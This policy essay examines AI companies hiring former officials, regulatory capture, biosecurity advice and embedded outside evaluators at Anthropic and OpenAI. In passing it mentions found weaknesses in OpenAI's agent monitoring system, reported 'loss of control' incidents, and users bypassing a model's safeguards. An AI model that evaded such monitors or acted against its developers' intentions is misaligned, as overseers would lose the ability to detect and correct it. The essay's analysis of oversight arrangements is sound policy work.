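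Safety advice also differs from lobbying in that it brings knowledge from government to the company, rather than taking the company's case to government. If a biodefence adviser's old colleagues leave government, she can no longer get the company a meeting, but she still understands why past weapons programmes failed. That knowledge can also go out of date, but not because of a change of administration.

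The findings on procurement apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's government sales, where a former official may know who makes the decisions and what they want. But the comparison with the weapons developers GAO studied is imperfect. Those companies build systems to the military's specifications, so they need people who know its procedures in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the government much the same models as they sell everyone else. GAO found few former officials at companies selling commercial products, but AI companies are doing more specialised defence work and may come to resemble weapons developers more closely.

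The danger in safety work is that a company may use the adviser's reputation in lobbying while ignoring her advice. Researchers could look for this by comparing how often she attends the company's meetings with officials and how often the company changes a test on her advice, but the companies publish neither figure.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* in January and February 2024, before most of the appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic. They interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

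The researchers counted a policy as regulatory capture only if it went against the public interest and industry influence had caused it. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI met that standard, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

When the experts described companies' influence on policy, they mentioned the revolving door less than other channels. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned companies setting the agenda, for example by telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing the race with China. Experts in 13 interviews mentioned direct advocacy, and those in 10 mentioned influence over universities.

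Two of the experts did not consider the revolving door a major issue in AI policy at that time. Others expected it to grow once rules came into force, because so few experts were independent of industry. One thought hiring could eventually reach the scale of the defence sector, since a company's fortunes might depend on how an agency interpreted one line of law.

The examples experts gave in interviews do not prove much. In two interviews, they brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official and known critic of the technology industry who later co-founded the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. He may have adopted his employer's interests, or he may have changed his mind as he learned about the technology.

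Another expert noted that after a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, it was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum in 2023. But those two were Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, and Schumer might well have invited them without a former aide's help.

A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who specialised in cybercrime. They gave Congress what the staffer called "genuinely helpful information", mixed with points that suited the company. A legislator would lose that information by ignoring such people, but would also absorb the company's case by trusting them completely.

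More recently, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and searched for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 examples. The revolving door was one of the patterns, but the most common were the promotion of ideas such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get round existing laws.

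This method counts what journalists reported, so it probably misses private advice and overcounts whatever makes news. It also does not show what the influence achieved. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers caution that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

The most recent count of individuals is the Revolving Door Project's tally of former Biden officials at AI companies. A count cannot distinguish between the four mechanisms, but the lobbying research suggests that contacts lose much of their value once they are out of power. A company that mainly wanted access to the Trump administration would therefore have had little reason to recruit from Biden's. Expertise and availability explain these hires better, although some of the former officials still know civil servants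 and members of Congress, and a company might also be preparing for the next Democratic president.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought the company was using warnings about AI to win rules that would hurt start-ups. He also drew attention to its staff. "Guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work," he said, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department?*

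That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the first charge. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of them. On staffing, Anthropic told The Daily Wire that it had employed people from the Biden administration but had recently appointed Chris Liddell, who had worked for Trump, to its board.

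The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors, but weaker evidence against the claim that it wants an advantage over its larger rivals. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it would spend little on compliance while its competitors had to catch up. Anthropic already tests its models for biological risk, so a rule requiring such tests would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't.

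Other writers doubt that large technology companies want such rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the industry has rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that many other groups will pressure an AI regulator, including teachers, doctors and lawyers whose work AI threatens. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews worried more that companies would weaken or prevent regulation. One thought companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not made AI into a successful business, but that reason no longer applies.

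Liddell's appointment is evidence against party bias but not against capture, because a company that wanted to influence whichever party was in power would also hire from both.

The staffing charge is most serious in the case of Elizabeth Kelly, whom The Daily Wire names as the head of Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team. Under Biden she was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), which tested Anthropic's models. If she had favoured a future employer, the institute would probably have treated Anthropic better than its competitors. But it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, and there is no public evidence that it was easier on either. A full check would compare the institute's private reports on the two companies' models.

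Shared outlook explains these moves better than favours do. People who worked on AI risk under Biden joined a company whose founders had worried about it for years. A shared outlook can still narrow debate, because officials and company staff with the same assumptions may overlook the same things.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who dealt with Anthropic during its dispute with the department, similarly feared that the "policy bias" of the company's people and culture would enter weapons design through its models.

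### Military sales and influence from inside

Critics on the left see the same appointments mainly as a route to defence contracts. Rogelberg reports a narrower worry from Gwanhoo Lee, a business-school professor, that Dan Driscoll's appointment could create a conflict of interest. The conflict could take two forms. If Driscoll and OpenAI discussed a job while he ran the Army, he might have favoured the company in office. If the talks began later, the worry is that he could use his contacts at the Pentagon to help the company. The dates of the talks and a record of his decisions about OpenAI would show whether he favoured it in office, and a log of his contacts with the Pentagon would help show whether he has used his access.

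Supporters of such moves argue that a former official can make a company safer from the inside. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can stop a release, and Paul Nakasone was one of its first members. A director can also demand information from management, while an official who stays in government may see a model only when the company offers access.

The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence on both views. Tarun Chhabra, who served on Biden's National Security Council, was on Anthropic's negotiating team. Anthropic still rejected the Pentagon's terms and lost a valuable customer, whereas Google and Elon Musk's xAI accepted them, according to The Daily Wire. A company that employed former officials only to sell to the military would probably have agreed to the terms.

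But this does not show that Chhabra or anyone else from government persuaded Anthropic to refuse, since its leaders had set the limits on military use themselves. OpenAI also employed former Pentagon officials, but it reached a deal. What a company's leaders want seems to explain these outcomes better than whether it employs former officials.

To show that a former official had influenced safety, a company would need to identify a test it added, a release it delayed or a safeguard it changed on the official's advice. No frontier developer has published such an example involving any of the prominent appointees. Examples may exist, since companies have reasons to keep such advice private, but for now the main reason to think these appointees influence safety from inside is the powers their posts give them.

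### From companies into government

People also move from industry into government. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, and he needed a waiver of the conflict-of-interest rules to work on AI policy because of his remaining investments. An official with this background may understand the industry much better than a career civil servant, and may also see its problems as investors do.

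In June 2025 the Army, which Driscoll then led, gave four technology executives part-time commissions as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, who had led OpenAI's research. The Army wanted their technical advice and said it would keep them away from work that could benefit their companies.

OpenAI announced its Defense Department pilot the same month. The timing is poor evidence of favouritism, because Anthropic had no executive in the unit and received an agreement with the same maximum value in July. Regular contact between executives and officers could still lead them to share an outlook, even if each executive stays out of decisions about their own company.

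Some people move from industry to government and back. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then tested models for the government, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The government would have struggled to train an expert like him, and the foundation now has a director who has seen several companies' models from outside. His position would be difficult only if he had to use one company's confidential information to judge another.

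Companies can also influence government without anyone changing jobs. Wei and colleagues heard that some government offices depend on outside money for technical staff, and that companies can provide some of that money. One expert thought such staff might make Congress less likely to pass the most extreme rules. If so, the reason may be capture, or it may be that technical staff spot rules that would not work.

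*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in AI those people often work for companies with an interest in the answer. Lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may become more dependent on these companies. The White House's loss of biosecurity staff increased this dependence.

### Testing a warning about biological risk

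Suppose a frontier developer brings a former biodefence official to a congressional hearing and warns that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon, so every developer should have to test for this. The warning may be correct. It also suits the company if the company already runs the tests, and more so if it sells models for biodefence.

The company's interest is a reason to check the warning, but not to reject it. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture excludes rules that protect the public, even if a company asked for them and profits from them. Not all companies gain from alarm. A developer gains from reassurance if it wants to release a powerful model quickly, or if it gives its models away and would find safeguards hard to enforce. A company may also want Congress to worry while its customers feel safe.

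It is easier to judge the warning after splitting it into parts that different evidence can settle.

| Claim | Who may gain from it | Independent evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Current models help novices with laboratory work | Developers that want rules for their rivals | A large randomised trial with current models, paid for by someone without a stake, with its main measure fixed in advance |
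| A rival's model is just as dangerous | Developers with stronger safeguards | One outside team giving every model the same unpublished questions |
| Our safeguards stop dangerous help | Developers that want to release a model | Outside experts trying to get past the safeguards in the version that customers use |
| Someone is trying to use AI for an attack | Companies and agencies that want money for biodefence | Supplier records, criminal cases, or intelligence that a cleared reviewer outside the agency has checked |
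| This rule would reduce the danger | Developers that already comply | A comparison of what the tests catch with what they cost small developers and researchers |

The trial with 153 novices is the best evidence on the first of these claims, but it falls short of that standard, partly because the developers' industry body helped to pay for it. The researchers published the main result even though it gave little support to the most alarming warnings. That makes the funding less worrying, though developers might also welcome a reassuring result. The trial provides no evidence on the claim in the last row, because a proposed rule can be useless even if the model is dangerous.

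Nobody can run the ideal test, but economic theory offers some help. Bertrand and colleagues summarise research on when a politician should believe a lobbyist known to be biased. The lobbyist is more credible if the two want much the same thing, if sending the message takes money or effort, or if someone can verify the message.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of real concern than testimony to Congress would be, because a company loses sales when it delays a model but risks little by testifying. That concern was not specifically about biology, however. Anthropic lost some honest customers by blocking their biology questions, which suggests that it took its own warnings seriously. Neither decision proves that the danger is as large as the company believes, because a company can sincerely overestimate it.

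A former biodefence official's testimony at the hearing is most useful if others can check it. It would help to know whether she gave the same warning before the company paid her, whether she has seen the test results herself, and what result would change her mind. If part of her reasoning is classified, Congress could ask a current official with the right clearance to examine it. A retired general from another field would add little to the scientific case, even if he were well known.

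Congress could also hear from someone with the opposite bias, such as a biologist whose research the safeguards have blocked or a developer that opposes the rule. If the company claims that its model doubles a novice's chance of success, the opponent has a strong incentive to ask how well the comparison group did without it. The former official can also challenge an opponent who claims that the risk is imaginary, by pointing to the smaller steps on which the trial's novices did better with AI.

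## What could do the work an adviser cannot

An adviser can warn a company about a dangerous model but cannot make it act. Better terms of appointment would make the warning harder to ignore. Independently checking the company's evidence, or stopping a release the company wants, requires access or power that the company cannot withdraw at will.

### Better terms for advisers

| Term | Weakness it addresses | Cost |
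|---|---|---|
| Written mandate on biological risk | The company can limit advisers to sales and partnerships | It may need new members who know biology |
| Access to unedited test results | Managers choose what advisers see | More people could leak dangerous details or trade secrets |
| Right to publish dissent | A confidentiality agreement can silence an adviser who resigns | An objection may show attackers where to look |
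| Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct | The company can drop a critic | It may have to keep a poor adviser |
| A set fee and no shares | An adviser with shares gains from a launch | Some experts will earn more elsewhere |
| Published conflicts of interest | Outsiders cannot tell who else pays the adviser | People with private clients may refuse the post |
| Written answers to advice by a deadline | Nobody has to explain why the company ignored a warning | Staff time, and records that could hurt the company in court |

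The mandate should name the decisions the company must consult its advisers on, such as changing a biological threshold or releasing a model that might have crossed one. Otherwise the company could meet the mandate by having them give a yearly talk on biosecurity.

The right to publish dissent is the hardest to design, because the details of an objection may themselves be dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has dealt with a similar problem. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within the organisation. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it tried to mark the conclusions that relied on evidence readers could not see, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An adviser could likewise say publicly that they objected and give the general reason,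 but send the details only to the board and CAISI.

Wider access also gives attackers more targets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive. A retired official working from a home computer would probably be easier to attack than METR.

The duty to answer in writing takes little effort by comparison. Suppose an adviser warns in writing that a company's customer checks would miss a front company buying for a foreign weapons programme. The company would have to improve the checks or explain why they are good enough, and its directors could read both the warning and the answer. Lawyers might make the answer evasive, but it would still show the directors that someone had raised the problem.

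### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Within a week, more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make the arrangement credible. The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish, to have no other significant business with the company, and to take no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations with expertise in different risks.

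Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, did not meet those conditions. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

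The arrangement for biology is weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. But it has the lowest of three tiers of access, in which evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio also helped build some of Anthropic's virology tests, so it is reviewing a field in which it has worked for the company.

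Anthropic has reason to be more careful here because a report on biological weapons could contain dangerous details. But a rule that requires its approval for everything published also lets it withhold findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic could limit its veto to hazardous information and let a government biologist settle disputes. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

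OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. None of the four organisations describes biological weapons as its focus.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the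 refusal.

In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He compared Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement also refers to "scoped rules of access".

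Evaluators need time as well as access. Two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed details or made overconfident mistakes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time.

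Some of the promised work has appeared. In October and November, METR published reviews of two other chapters of Anthropic's August report, the ones on misalignment and automated research. In a separate three-week exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. On biology, SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report.

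### A revolving door among evaluators

Evaluators can have the same conflicts of interest as former officials. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and staff with one another and with AI companies. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

The Forum has a standard for conflicts of interest, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it has large gaps and that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to join a company, or to be invited back, has a reason to be lenient. US law at least makes officials withdraw from decisions about a company while they are negotiating for a job there.

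The financial links can be large. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of the organisation's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees 6%. Transluce had taken no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. The donors have no editorial control, but an organisation that gets more than a third of its income from AI companies' employees might still worry about losing that money.

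Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations captured. The evidence is not strong enough to support that, since METR has published weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems. Most people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked at or with an AI company. Excluding all of them would leave evaluators who are independent but easier to mislead. Waiting periods and full disclosure of past employers would exclude fewer people.

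### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: its own monitoring, including for biological threats; an internal team to check that monitoring; an outside auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

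The accord may have had some effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic both cited it when they announced their evaluators. But more than two weeks before they signed it, both had already promised to admit evaluators.

State laws could make some outside checks compulsory. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California's registry of AI auditors may help a company or regulator find an auditor, but it does not by itself make anyone commission an audit. California can also sue, and did so in November 2026, when its attorney general cited 80 incidents at OpenAI that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company and change its later behaviour, but it usually comes too late to stop a particular release.

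No federal framework requires developers to test for biological risk before a public release, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026).

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted a model over biological risk.

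| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Biological expertise | Power to compel | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | The company sets it | The company chooses the testers | Often specialist firms | None | Already in use |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Employee-like for METR, narrow for SecureBio | METR can publish without approval; SecureBio cannot | SecureBio | None | METR reviews published; biology review under way |
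| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Different for each organisation | OpenAI can ask for redactions | Not the stated focus | None | Agreements announced in November |
| White House accord | Left to each company | The company chooses the auditor | Biosecurity is a listed area, with no required expertise | None | Signed; two companies have named evaluators |
| California's auditor registry | None by itself | Depends on the registration rules | Depends on who registers | None by itself | Too early to judge |
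| Illinois's annual audits | Untested | Untested | Untested | State law requires the audit | Starts in 2028 |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Public body | Can appoint outside experts | Can fine companies and restrict models | Powers in force since August |

A biodefence specialist might achieve more as one of the Commission's appointed experts than on a company's council, because a company could not safely ignore the Commission's findings the way it can ignore its own council's.

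### What biosecurity specialists propose

Panjabi wants each of his triggers to come with a response agreed in advance. For orders of dangerous AI-generated DNA sequences, he proposes putting watermarks and tracing tools in the software that designs such sequences. He also wants wider screening of orders, but he wrote in October 2026 that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

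Specialists at a workshop held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris also strongly favoured "if-then" rules of this kind, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

Panjabi's plan needs more detail, though. A watermark can help someone notice a dangerous order only if it is in place before the order arrives, and it doesn't determine what happens next. A full plan might require the supplier to hold the order and call the FBI the same day, and it might name the official who decides whether to release the order. Panjabi's work for Flagship Pioneering is a possible conflict of interest, but wider screening would probably add costs for the biotechnology companies Flagship founds. He also serves on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which recommended the tracing tools.

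SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* focuses on who controls the tests. Companies often set the scope of outside testing themselves, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. If a company tests only whether its model helps with known pathogens, for example, a good result doesn't show whether the model helps with new ones. SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses, and to standardise the tests so that people can compare scores. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found.

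SecureBio would gain from this because more required tests would mean more work for evaluators, but its argument about scope is still sound. The purchasing rule would be easier to pass than a general law, but it would not reach a developer that doesn't want government customers. Legal protection could also weaken a company's reason to be careful if it covered dangers the tests missed. There would first have to be agreement on the tests, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether a developer's biological safeguards work.

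*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes compulsory biosecurity tests before deployment, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and mandatory reports of incidents. A federal body such as CAISI would set the standards. Companies that did well on independent audits and other safeguards could receive tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. The plan would also require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

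Several people behind the Harvard report have links to government or Anthropic. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser. Her core group of advisers included Jill Hruby, a member of Anthropic's council, and Jason Matheny, a former trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The acknowledgements name both without mentioning Anthropic. The team also consulted people at AI companies. Anthropic could benefit from compulsory tests, so readers should be able to see these links, although they do not make the recommendations wrong.

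### A warning one week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today a biologist on its red team reports that the model solved a weapons-planning problem that normally needs one of a few world-leading specialists. A second biologist cannot reproduce the result. The model may have crossed a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, but finding out would take three weeks.

Members of an ordinary advisory council may hear nothing before the launch. With better terms, they would receive both biologists' notes on Tuesday, recommend a delay on Thursday and get a written answer before Monday. The chief executive could still answer that the safeguards are good enough and release the model. A council of generals and former senators would also have to find a biologist before it could recommend anything useful.

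An embedded evaluator with METR's level of access could see the notes today, spend the week asking why the two biologists disagree, and warn the directors. They could not stop the launch, but they could later publish that it went ahead with the question unresolved, and the company might delay to avoid such a disclosure. An evaluator on SecureBio's present terms, reviewing a chapter of an earlier report, might never see the new result. The evaluators at OpenAI might also miss it, because they are looking for models that act against their developers' intentions.

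A regulator could stop the launch if the law required the company to report such a result within a day and allowed a three-week suspension. But if one alarm in ten were real, the regulator would hold up nine harmless models, for a total of 27 weeks, for each dangerous one it caught. Those delays may be justified if they prevent a pandemic, but they would slow the work of some drug researchers. The regulator could reduce the disruption by letting vetted laboratories use the model during the suspension.

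The European Commission probably could not finish an evaluation in a week. It could restrict the model in Europe later, but only after people had begun to use it. If the developer had let people download the model's weights, nobody could recall every copy.

The US government has already restricted a model without a settled procedure. After Anthropic released Fable in 2026, officials worried that users could bypass its safeguards, and they raised their concerns in informal talks. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions. The dispute was about cyber capabilities, where danger is easier to measure than in biology.

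Delaying a launch also does not stop the company's own staff from using the model. According to IAPS's *After Mythos*, the government's existing testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. While the biologists in the example worked out who was right, the regulator would also need the power to limit internal use and to check that the company had protected the weights from theft.
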